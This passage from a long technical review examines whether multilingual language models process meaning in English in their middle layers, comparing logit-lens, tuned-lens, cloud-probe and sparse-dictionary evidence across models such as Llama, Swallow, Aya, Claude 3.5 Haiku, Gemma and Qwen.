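| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Nouns and verbs usually appeared in English in the middle layers before the model produced them in the output language, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, articles and prepositions rarely did. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English, but it did not show English versions of the French words for "the" or "of the".

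Of the four models, those trained on more languages showed less English, although the models also differ in many other ways. Schut and colleagues suggest that size may also matter, because smaller models have less capacity and so rely more on English. Their data doesn't support this well. Aya-23-35B is half the size of Llama-3.1-70B and showed the least English, while Mixtral-8x22B, which they count among the smaller models, has more total parameters than Llama-3.1-70B, though it uses only some of them for each token.

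Their best argument for the stronger claim doesn't depend on the logit lens. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a topic. To get one for love, for example, they can subtract the vector for "hate" from the vector for "love":

new vector = old vector + γ × (vector for "love" − vector for "hate")

where γ sets the strength of the push. Schut and colleagues made steering vectors for 72 target words in five languages and counted a success when the generated sentence contained the word without becoming incoherent. Vectors made from English text generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were both in another language and a vector from that language was available.

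This result is about what changes the output, so it is better evidence about computation than a reading from a middle layer. But English vectors could steer better even in a shared space with no special place for English, because a model that knows English best may produce less noisy vectors from English sentences. The vectors for the same concept were also fairly similar across languages, as expected if the languages share much of the concept.

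### Adding Japanese to the training text

Comparing Llama 2 with models trained on much more Japanese is a more direct way to study the data mix. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, did this with three models of 13 billion parameters and 40 layers:

- Llama 2, trained on 2,000 billion tokens, of which 89.70% were English and 0.10% Japanese.
- Swallow, which is Llama 2 after continued pretraining (further training of the finished model) on another 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English.
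- LLM-jp, trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

They used 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Because many Japanese words take several tokens, they calculated the probability of each word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, feeding the correct token back into the model at each step. They then ran the three tasks that Wendler and colleagues had used.

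| Task | Llama 2 | Swallow | LLM-jp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or completing Japanese | English | English and Japanese | Japanese, with almost no English |
| Translating French to Japanese | English | English and Japanese | Mainly Japanese |
| Producing Chinese | English | English and some Japanese | More Japanese than English |
| Producing French | English | English and some Japanese | More English than Japanese |

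The last two rows concern languages that were rare in the Japanese models' training text. In LLM-jp, the more prominent of its two main languages was the one closer to the output language. This was Japanese for Chinese, with which it shares many characters, and English for French. Swallow mostly followed the same pattern, except that Japanese was more prominent when it translated Chinese into French. Zhong and colleagues suspected that French–Chinese word pairs in Swallow's training data caused this exception but could not easily check.

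Swallow's overall data mix is far less than 90% Japanese. Across both rounds of training, it was trained on about 92 billion tokens of Japanese and 1,804 billion of English, or roughly 4% and 86% of the total. LLM-jp was trained on 150 billion of each, so the two models differ much more in English than in Japanese. This suggests that English persists in Swallow because of how much English it was trained on, and that a few percent of Japanese at the end of training is enough to make Japanese readable alongside it. *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, by Alabi and colleagues (2024), is consistent with this. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) summarises it as finding that models adapted to a new language keep developing their predictions in the original model's language until the final layers.

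The models' vocabularies differ as well as their data mixes. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, Swallow 43,176 and LLM-jp 96,867, and Llama 2 represents many Japanese characters as bytes. A word's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so words split into more tokens tend to score lower. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token word scores 0.5 and a three-token word scores 0.125. Some of the Japanese that the lens shows in Swallow and LLM-jp may therefore be visible because of their larger vocabularies rather than their training data.

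*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, used a newer LLM-jp and added Chinese, French and Arabic models. On fill-in-the-blank tests in each model's specialist language, most of the models with continued pretraining still relied mainly on English, while the models trained from scratch on a mixture relied mainly on their own language. Jais, one of the models trained from scratch, relied mainly on Arabic although its training text was 59.0% English and 29.4% Arabic, so a language doesn't seem to need a majority of the data to become a latent language. The French model Lucie sometimes favoured English words, probably because some of them are also French words.

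In translation, the models trained from scratch on a mixture could also switch latent language partway through their layers. A latent language close to the input language peaked first, then one closer to the output language, and finally the output language itself. A model's latent language therefore depends on the task and the layer, and a single label per model can hide this variation.

### When the answer depends on the country

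Zhong and colleagues also asked questions whose answers differ between countries, where a lean towards English could affect the content of the answer as well as its language. In the 2024 version of their study, they asked in Japanese which month the Japanese school year begins. Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, the usual month in the United States, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. The wrong month appeared at only one layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp.

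For the 2025 version, they wrote 49 questions. A model first answered each question twice with the country named, in English about the United States and in Japanese about Japan, which gave two reference answers. They then asked in Japanese about "our country" and tracked the probabilities of both answers through the layers. Llama 2 favoured the American answer for most of the middle layers and switched to the Japanese one near the end, while the Japanese models favoured the Japanese answer from earlier layers. When asked for the official language of "our country", however, Llama 2 gave the wrong final answer, English.

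September and April are different months, so this goes beyond which language the words are in. The data mix evidently affects which facts a model retrieves first, but partly by changing how much text about Japan it was trained on. Llama 2 might favour the American school year because it was trained on more text about American schools, even if its concepts were not tied to English.

### Does a consistent latent language help?

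If models thought in one language, disturbing that language should make them perform worse. Ozaki, Hiraoka and colleagues (*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, 2025) tested this on versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp-3 with 1 to 1.8 billion parameters. They asked the models for translations and facts about countries, with 2,000 questions per setting. Before each question, they put long passages about Japan, China or the United States, in Japanese, Chinese or English, with an instruction to behave like a person from that country. The passages filled between 20% and 100% of the available input.

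They measured consistency with a score based on the logit lens. For a language v,

score(v) = Σ w × D / Σ w

D is how much the predicted probabilities change from one layer to the next (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and w is the probability of language v at the two layers combined. The sums include only steps after which a language other than v is the most probable. A model's consistency score is the lowest score of any language, and a lower score means the model is more consistent. If consistency helps, accuracy should correlate negatively with the score.

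On questions about countries, the correlations between accuracy and the score ran from −0.97 to +0.98. With English questions and passages, LLM-jp-3's accuracy fell from 22% to 17% and its score rose from 0.10 to 0.13 as the passages grew longer, a correlation of −0.97. Gemma 3's accuracy fell further in the same setting, from 29% to 12%, while its latent language remained English and its score stayed at about 0.02. When LLM-jp-3 read Japanese passages before English questions, its latent language changed from Japanese to English as the passages grew longer, but its accuracy showed no steady trend. Ozaki and colleagues concluded that a model does not always need a consistent latent language to do well.

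That conclusion is fair for these small models, but the test is too weak to show that latent language is irrelevant. Each correlation rests on five points, and a long passage can harm both accuracy and consistency without either affecting the other. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 answered almost no Japanese or Chinese questions correctly, so there was too little variation in accuracy to correlate with consistency. The consistency score is also odd because it averages the size of the changes instead of counting them, so a model that switches language once with a large jump scores worse than one that switches ten times with small jumps.

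### Why the choice of lens changes the language

All of these findings rely on the logit lens in some way. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several tools to the same vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages, to test whether tools other than the logit lens would find the same latent language.

The plain logit lens can mislead because it treats a middle-layer vector as though it were a final one, while a model may arrange information differently at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. In most layers, the average probabilities it gave differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of two models from another family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed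 by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM, the plain lens often returned the token that the model had last read.

The tuned lens corrects for this by adding a learned conversion step:

probabilities at layer j = softmax(U(A h + b))

As before, h is the vector at layer j and U is the output matrix. Researchers keep the model fixed and train a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer so that the resulting probabilities match those of the model's last layer as closely as possible.

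This makes the tuned lens better at predicting a model's final output, but it causes a problem when looking for a latent language. When Llama 2 translates "fleur" into Chinese, the last layer predicts 花. Training a lens to match that layer rewards it for turning any trace of "flower" into 花, so Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens.

An experiment by Zhong and colleagues suggests that the conversion might require only a fixed shift. For 30 English–Japanese word pairs, they averaged the difference between Swallow's vectors at layer 40 and at layer 26, where English usually dominated. Adding this average difference at layer 26 changed the top predictions from English to Japanese. The tuned lens can learn such a shift through b alone, and can use A to make the shift depend on the target language.

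Bayazit and colleagues generated short continuations from middle-layer vectors on open-ended text and identified their language automatically. The plain lens produced much more English than it had in controlled tasks with known answers. The tuned lens moved probability towards the language of the task. The plain lens may exaggerate English because English words are easy to reach from a vector that isn't yet ready for output, while the tuned lens may hide English that is present.

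### Where the vectors lie

Bayazit and colleagues also used a tool that ignores the vocabulary altogether and looks at where a vector lies among other vectors. At each layer, they took vectors from up to 100 texts in each language and fitted a bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian distribution) to each language. A new vector h then gets a probability for each language ℓ according to how well it fits that language's cloud:

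q(ℓ) = N(h; μℓ, Σℓ) / (sum of the same quantity over all languages)

Here μℓ is the centre of the cloud, Σℓ describes its spread and N is the density of the cloud at h.

A vector can lie in the French cloud and still point more towards the output vector for "flower" than towards the one for "fleur". The cloud probe would classify it as French and the logit lens would decode it as English, and both results would be correct because the methods measure different things. Results on open-ended questions roughly fit this pattern, with the cloud probe giving much less probability to English than the logit lens did. The gap was especially clear in Llama-3.1 between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. There, the lens still showed a strong English lean, while the cloud probe already favoured the language of the question.

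The cloud probe is also an imperfect measure of sharing. Holmström and colleagues studied a closely related method that, before fitting such clouds, discards the directions along which vectors vary least and keeps enough to account for 98% of the variation. Bayazit and colleagues take the same step. In some models, including Qwen3 and the larger BLOOM models, this step left only two directions at the layers where the method reported most sharing. Those two held almost no information about language, so the method overstated sharing. It understated sharing in XGLM-4.5B, which scored 0.03 for mixing between languages, as low as an English-only model, although it transferred well from English to other languages. Holmström and colleagues did not test Llama 2, Aya-23 or Apertus, so the size of the error in Bayazit's comparison is unknown.

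This probe has a more basic limitation as a test of whether models think in English. It can show that languages have converged, but not that they have converged on English. Researchers fit the French cloud to the vectors of French text, wherever those lie. If a model moved French sentences into exactly the region that English sentences occupy, the two clouds would coincide, and the probe would split its probability between them.

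### English weakens from Llama 2 to Aya-23 to Apertus

Estimates of how much English the middle layers contain vary by tool, but models measured with the same tool fall in a fairly clear order. In controlled translation tasks where English was neither the source nor the target, Bayazit and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B assigned relatively high probability to English words. That probability was lower in Aya-23-8B and lower still in Apertus-8B, a model built for a very wide range of languages, where the target language became dominant earlier.

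Bayazit and colleagues ranked these models by their accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam-style questions in 44 languages, because the developers of many of them haven't fully disclosed their training mixtures. Llama-2-7B scored 27.7%, Aya-23-8B 40.1% and Apertus-8B 53.1%. A higher score probably reflects more non-English training text, but it also reflects better data and more training overall. The three models are similar in size, so scale can't explain the trend.

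The cloud probe gives less orderly results. Llama 2's vectors sometimes fell into the English cloud and sometimes into the cloud of another wrong language. Aya-23's vectors shifted markedly toward English, but only in the middle layers. In Apertus, nearly all wrong assignments were to languages other than English. OLMo-2, a mostly English model, kept its languages in separate regions at almost every layer. A model trained mainly on English can therefore still place other languages far from it.

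### During training and after instruction tuning

Comparing snapshots of one model during training avoids the differences between model families. Only OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B had publicly available snapshots. Bayazit and colleagues matched ten from each, spanning 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens.

In OLMo-2, the cloud probe confidently assigned vectors to one language from the first snapshot onwards. The logit lens became similarly confident only after the first 20–30% of training. It also confidently chose a language other than the text's in a moderate and slowly growing share of cases, which the cloud probe rarely did. In Apertus, both probes' results changed sharply between roughly 20% and 40% of the way through training, after which both assigned about 90% of the probability in the late layers to a single language. Most of the changes in both models were in the late layers.

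The two probes seldom agreed on the language, least of all in Apertus. Their disagreement persisted throughout training, which suggests that they disagree because they measure different things, not just because training was incomplete.

Instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, had little effect on the latent language these probes detect, which seems to depend mainly on pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues had expected tuning to push models towards English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. But average probabilities barely changed after tuning, and much less than they had during pretraining. The comparison covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

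### From what can be read to what is computed

Neither kind of probe changes the model, so neither can show what the model uses. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) argues that finding a property in a vector doesn't show that later layers depend on it. An intervention can show this dependence by altering the vector and observing the output.

In some intervention experiments, English does have a special role. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) altered vectors at the layer where the choice of output language takes effect. Changing the whole vector pushed 76–97% of outputs into English, while the same kind of change towards a closely related language had almost no effect at that layer. Changing only a few dictionary features left the share of English outputs at its normal 0–5%, so the push towards English is spread across many features. This fits what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude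 3.5 Haiku, where English is the default output of features shared across languages. However, a model could default to English output and still reason in a way that isn't specific to any language.

Evidence on the reasoning itself is more mixed. Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, copied activations from one run of a model into another. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* describes the result as concepts that are independent of language but aligned with English, which is close to what Wendler and colleagues had proposed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, dispute the idea that models think in English, because models sometimes do better on a task in another language. They instead identify a small core of parameters that serves all languages. Liu, Zhao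 and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that predictions inside reasoning models develop in much the same way across languages, broadly matching the pattern in English. They take this as a sign of reasoning centred on English, although a shared process that belongs to no language would also look the same in every language.

The data mix very probably changes which language's words can be read from the middle layers. The Japanese models, the four models that Schut and colleagues compared and the sequence from Llama 2 to Apertus all support this, even if vocabulary accounts for part of the effect. It is less certain that the data mix changes the computation behind those words. The results from the questions about school years and official languages suggest that it does, but they could reflect either the language of a concept or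 the amount of training text about a country. A better test would run the same interventions on models that have the same vocabulary, size and training method and differ only in their proportions of English. Such models would have to be trained from scratch.

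## A larger Claude model shares more features across languages, March 2025 and after

Probes of latent language show which language a model's middle layers most resemble, but not how much of the model two languages share. In a March 2025 paper from Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the same question in three languages, then measured how many features are shared between languages in Haiku and in a smaller Anthropic model. Haiku shared more, the opposite of what the capacity argument predicts. Later work on open models confirms that features are widely shared, but gives much weaker evidence that size is the cause.

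### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku three prompts, each asking for the opposite of one word ("small", "petit" or "小") and ending with an opening quotation mark. To follow the computation, they used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to its own layer and every later one. They then drew a graph showing which active features raised or lowered the activity of others, and kept only the parts with the most influence on the answer.

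The three graphs had almost the same structure:

1. Features for small size are active on the word "small", "petit" or "小".
2. On the last token, features for opposites become active in the middle layers.
3. Both groups help to activate features that promote words meaning "large".
4. Other features track the language of the prompt, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. They steer the output towards "large", "grand" or "大".

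Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to stay in all three graphs, so a feature could be active in every language without mattering equally to each answer.

A graph of this kind describes the transcoder's approximation of Haiku, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They made three swaps:

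- **Operation.** They turned down the features for opposites and turned up features for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Operand.** They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.
- **Language.** In the first few layers, they replaced the features that track the prompt's language with those for another language. Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

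The swaps are better evidence of sharing than the count of 20 out of 27. Features taken from English text had the right effect in a Chinese prompt, so the later layers must use them in much the same way in both languages. The synonym features had to be raised to an unnatural six times their normal activity, but they began to work at about four times in all three languages.

Lindsey and colleagues chose this example from their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also doesn't explain why attention moves information from one token to another, and the link from "opposite" to "large" seems to depend partly on attention.

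English keeps a special role in these graphs, mainly near the output. Because the shared features connect most strongly to English words, French and Chinese depend more on extra features that promote a particular word in a particular language. The features for an English quotation mark work less directly, by suppressing other features that would both inhibit the English word "large" and promote its equivalents in languages such as French.

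### Counting shared features in two models

To find out how common such features are, Lindsey and colleagues ran a broader experiment:

1. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese.
2. They ran each version through the model and recorded every feature that became active anywhere in the paragraph.
3. For each paragraph, layer and pair of languages, they calculated the feature overlap.
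4. They repeated the calculation with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, as a baseline.
5. They compared the results for Haiku with those for a smaller model.

As usual, overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that do not share an alphabet.

That detail strengthens the case that the features reflect meaning. An English paragraph about Marseille and its French translation both contain "Marseille", and probably other shared words such as "port" and "population". A model that recognised only spellings could activate the same features on both, and the baseline wouldn't reveal this, because unrelated paragraphs share fewer such words. A Chinese translation would have almost no spellings in common with either paragraph.

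Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features" between languages compared with the smaller model. Anthropic didn't specify which layers or language pairs the figure covers, or whether it had subtracted the baseline. It took the result as further evidence of "conceptual universality", a space of meanings that exists apart from any language, and suggested that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another. Shared features would help with such transfer, but the experiment did not test whether it happens.

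### Two models and two dictionaries

Anthropic attributes the increase to scale, but comparing two models can't separate the effect of scale from the effects of their other differences. The smaller model is almost certainly the 18-layer one that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used to develop the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Anthropic has not disclosed either model's parameter count or how much text in each language it was trained on. If the smaller model's training data contained little Chinese, that could explain why it shared so few features between Chinese and the other two languages. The larger gain for Chinese would then come partly from the data mix.

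Text length is another complication. Jermyn and Gurnee reported in September 2025 that overlap rises with length, which doesn't directly favour either model if both read the same paragraphs. But their check on first and last sentences suggests that the shared representation becomes fuller as a model reads. If so, a model that makes better use of context could build it up sooner and score higher over a whole paragraph, which might explain part of Haiku's advantage.

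Ameisen and colleagues also trained separate dictionaries for the two models, with 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku. They substituted the largest 18-layer dictionary for that model's feed-forward neurons and tested it on tokens the original model had predicted correctly but without great confidence. The substitute agreed with the original on only 50% of these tokens. The features therefore miss much of what the model computes, and what they miss may differ between the two models.

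Even two dictionaries for the same model can differ greatly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values between runs. The runs shared only 30% of their features.

This weakens Anthropic's result less than it might seem, because Lindsey and colleagues never had to match a feature in Haiku with one in the smaller model. They compared languages inside each dictionary, then compared the two overlaps. The instability matters only if retraining a dictionary would change the overlap it gives, which it might. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that reappear across training runs carry most of the useful information, while unstable ones respond mainly to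 rare surface forms. A rare surface form usually belongs to one language, so a dictionary with more unstable features would show less overlap for the same model. Training several dictionaries for each model would show how large this effect is.

### Shared grammar in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B

Researchers can use open models to vary the data mix while holding size constant. Brinkmann and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B, which they say was trained on over 90% English text, with Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a classifier to detect the concept from middle-layer vectors. They then compared the classifiers' most influential features across languages.

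The overlap between languages was similar in the two models, with few exceptions. In both, grammatical concepts that occur in more languages tended to share more features across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. As a rough baseline, different grammatical concepts shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features, so a few features that respond to everything do not account for all the overlap between languages.

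The classifiers depended heavily on the shared features. In Llama-3-8B, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%.

Brinkmann and colleagues also raised single features to artificially high values while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed one property of the translation (tense, number or gender) and rarely affected the other two. For some concepts, raising one feature was not enough to make the change, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

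Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a balanced data mix may not be necessary for shared grammar if the training data is large enough. The similarity between the two models supports this, but the dictionaries used to analyze them may exaggerate that similarity. Both dictionaries were trained on the Pile, a mostly English text collection, so they probably represent concepts that occur in English better than those found only in other languages. This would raise the measured overlap between languages in both models and hide a difference between them. When the researchers replaced Llama-3-8B's vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 93% of its predictive performance in English and French, but only 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese.

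### Gemma 3 at three sizes

The most useful open evidence on size comes from *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), which covers three of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their dictionaries all have 16,384 features per layer and similar settings. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in either the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet, so it is possible to change only the script of a sentence.

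For each sentence, Karne recorded the features active on the last token. The averages over all layers of the largest model were:

| Sentences compared | What differs | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic script | Script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
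| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

Rewording an English sentence already reduces the overlap to 0.63, so an overlap of 0.39 with a reworded Russian version is substantial. The overlap with the Russian version peaked at 0.57, a little below the middle of the model.

The same pattern appeared at all three sizes, with noisier curves in the smallest model and nearly identical baselines. Karne did not report that overlap increased with size, but the aim was to check that the pattern held in general, so this does not show that there was no trend. Still, a doubling of overlap, as between Anthropic's two models, would probably have stood out across a 27-fold difference in parameters. English and Russian also have different alphabets, and Anthropic saw the largest gain when alphabets differed.

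Other evidence on size is mixed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports more shared features in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion, but for planted triggers, not for translations. Some studies using other measures find that larger models move away from the shared space.

Karne's results also suggest that Anthropic's choice of languages matters. At layer 53, among features that were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and had labels describing its content, 7% were inactive on an English paraphrase, but 30% were inactive on the Serbian version. English, French and Chinese all have plenty of training text, so overlap among them may overstate how far features extend to other languages.

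### How the dictionary changes the overlap

Karne repeated the measurements on the 27-billion-parameter model with a dictionary of 262,000 features, 16 times as many as before. Overlap fell throughout, although the model was the same. Karne attributes this to sparser activity in the wider dictionary. Another likely reason is that a wide dictionary can split one feature into several more specific ones.

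Suppose an English sentence and its French translation each activate 10 features and share 6 of them. The overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. If a wider dictionary splits two of the shared features into separate English and French versions, each sentence still activates 10 features, but they share only 4. The overlap is now 4/16, or 0.25.

If Anthropic used its largest dictionary for each model, Haiku's had 30 million features and the smaller model's had 10 million. By this reasoning, the larger dictionary should have lowered Haiku's overlap, so it can't easily explain Haiku's higher score. But a larger model may also represent more concepts, in which case 30 million features could describe Haiku more coarsely than 10 million describe the smaller model.

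The measured overlap also depends on how researchers combine the tokens of a text. When Karne took the maximum over all tokens of a sentence instead of using the last one, overlap rose to nearly 1, and translations no longer scored clearly higher than unrelated sentences. Allowing more features to be active at once produced larger and noisier sets but did not change the order of the comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionaries came from a different project, changing only the script of a Serbian sentence gave an overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma, but the order of the comparisons was again the same. The order within one model thus seems fairly robust, while the absolute values depend on both the model and the dictionary.

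### Larger differences between families than between sizes

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, compared five models from four families with a single procedure. Each model solved school mathematics problems separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, then trained a dictionary at each selected layer on the model's own written reasoning. Every dictionary allowed 128 active features per token. They measured

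shared fraction = (number of features active in both languages) / 128

They also trained a second dictionary at each layer, with an added objective that rewarded similar features for the same problem in different languages. The last column below shows the number of training vectors they collected for each model, divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Parameters | Shared fraction, ordinary dictionary | Shared fraction, added objective | Training vectors per layer |
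|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 87–96% | 85–94% | 122,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 11–62% | 16–67% | 252,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 13–51% | 24–69% | 387,000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% | 9–39% | 59,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 4–6% | 1–17% | 46,000 |

The two Qwen models are the only pair that differ mainly in size, and their results are very close. At the same relative depth, Qwen3-1.7B shared 40.2% of its active features (layer 24 of 28) and Qwen3-4B shared 40.0% (layer 31 of 36). In the last layers examined, the smaller model shared more. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale. Their results show that size can't be the main reason for the differences in this group, but the families differ in training data as well as architecture. An increase from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters is also a small test of scale.

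The figures for Gemma and Llama are poor measures of how much meaning these models share across languages. Gemma-3-4B shared about 90% of its active features regardless of the problem, so most of those features can't represent the content of a particular problem. When Bogdanov and Huang replaced the values of shared features in Gemma with values from another language, the effect on the model's predictions was about the same whether the new values came from the same problem or a different one. They also examined the most consistently shared features in four of the models and found that many responded to the punctuation or the verb that introduces an answer.

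A shared fraction is also larger than the overlap score for the same pair of texts. If each text activates 128 features and the two share a fraction φ of them, the overlap is φ/(2 − φ). Gemma's 90% therefore corresponds to an overlap of 0.82. This is still far above the 0.39 that Karne found for English and Russian in a larger Gemma, though the texts and dictionaries also differ.

The 4–6% figure for Llama is hard to reconcile with other work on the same model family. Brinkmann and colleagues found many shared grammatical features in Llama-3-8B, and Karne found overlap well above the baseline in Llama-3.1-8B. One reason may be that Bogdanov and Huang examined layers 11 to 27 of the 3-billion-parameter model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that features shared by 9 to 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B were concentrated in the early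 to middle layers.

A lack of data for training the dictionaries may be another reason Llama and Phi shared the least. These two models had the least data because Llama solved only 60 problems in all six languages and Phi only 63. Each Llama dictionary had to learn 12,288 features from about 46,000 vectors, while Brinkmann and colleagues used 250 million tokens.

The added objective raised the shared fraction in the last layer examined from 4% to 17% in Llama and from 16% to 39% in Phi without changing the models, which shows how much measured sharing depends on the dictionary. But a higher overlap doesn't guarantee that features do the same job in both languages. Bogdanov and Huang measured how much the model's predictions changed, per shared feature, when they swapped values between languages. The new dictionaries reduced this change at all 25 Qwen layers, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama and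 none of 16 in Gemma.

### One dictionary for several models

A common dictionary would remove some of these problems. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own components for converting its vectors into the common features and back. The common dictionary accounted for 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' vectors as separate dictionaries did. For the same text, a feature's activity was 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as when the researchers trained separate dictionaries and matched their features afterwards.

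Ognev and colleagues can also add a new model without changing the dictionary by training only its two conversion components. They developed the method so that researchers could reuse descriptions of features, but it would also suit a study of scale. Researchers could attach several sizes of one model family to the same dictionary and measure the overlap between translations in each. The training pushes the models to select the same features for the same text, which could hide some of the differences between them, so the study would still need an ordinary dictionary for each model as a check, preferably several with different random starting values.

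## Larger models that work more in the language of the prompt, 2025–2026

Anthropic found more features shared across languages in the larger of two Claude models. Two months later, Lim, Aji and Cohn (May 2025) reported what looks like the opposite trend in open models. The middle layers of their smaller models stayed close to English whatever the language of the question, while those of the larger models moved towards the question's own language. The larger models also got more answers right, but their answers were hardly more consistent across languages. Lim and colleagues argue that a model with more capacity can maintain a separate space for each language, and that this separation makes it harder to use in one language what the model learned in another.

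### Six models and three multiple-choice tests

They used Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They describe both families as trained mainly in English, although Alibaba lists 29 supported languages for Qwen 2.5. The models took three tests:

- Belebele, a reading comprehension test that human translators put into 122 languages.
- mMMLU, a set of questions on world knowledge and problem solving, also translated by people, in 15 languages.
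- mHellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference in 10 languages, translated by machine.

Each prompt gives a question and its lettered options in one language, and the model answers with a letter. Lim and colleagues measured consistency as the Spearman rank correlation between a model's rankings of the options in two languages. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

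They also measured positive transfer from language A to language B:

positive transfer = questions correct in both A and B / questions correct in A

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in French and 50 in Turkish, with 42 correct in both. Transfer from French to Turkish is 42/60, or 0.70, and from Turkish to French it is 42/50, or 0.84. If success in the two languages were unrelated, the model would still be expected to answer half of its 60 correct French questions correctly in Turkish, so the baseline for the 0.70 is 0.50.

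By this reasoning, Qwen 3B transfers rather little between languages. On Belebele, it averaged 51.7% accuracy and a positive transfer of 0.599, about 8 points above the baseline. On mMMLU, it averaged 47.8% accuracy and a positive transfer of 0.662, about 18 points above the baseline. These margins probably overstate sharing, because easy questions are easy in every language.

The third measure looks inside the model. At every fourth layer, Lim and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the answer options written out in the language of the question, and of the same options in English:

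log ratio = log(probability of native options / probability of English options)

Suppose that at one layer, the Hindi options for a Hindi question have a probability of 0.02 and the English ones 0.08. The ratio is 0.25 and its natural logarithm is −1.4, so the vector lies closer to English. If the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.03 four layers later, the log ratio is 1.1 and the vector lies closer to Hindi.

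### Where the larger models leave English

In Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 3B, the log ratio followed the pattern that Wendler and colleagues had seen in Llama 2, at least from the middle layers onwards. The vectors were closer to English in the middle layers and closer to the native language again near the end. In Gemma 27B, the native language overtook English at layer 22, about halfway through, and stayed ahead. Qwen 7B and 32B showed a similar change at layers 4 and 40 respectively.

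Those numbers don't consistently follow model size. Qwen 7B behaved like the large models, while the larger Gemma 9B behaved like the small ones. The change also came very early in Qwen 7B but past the middle of Qwen 32B.

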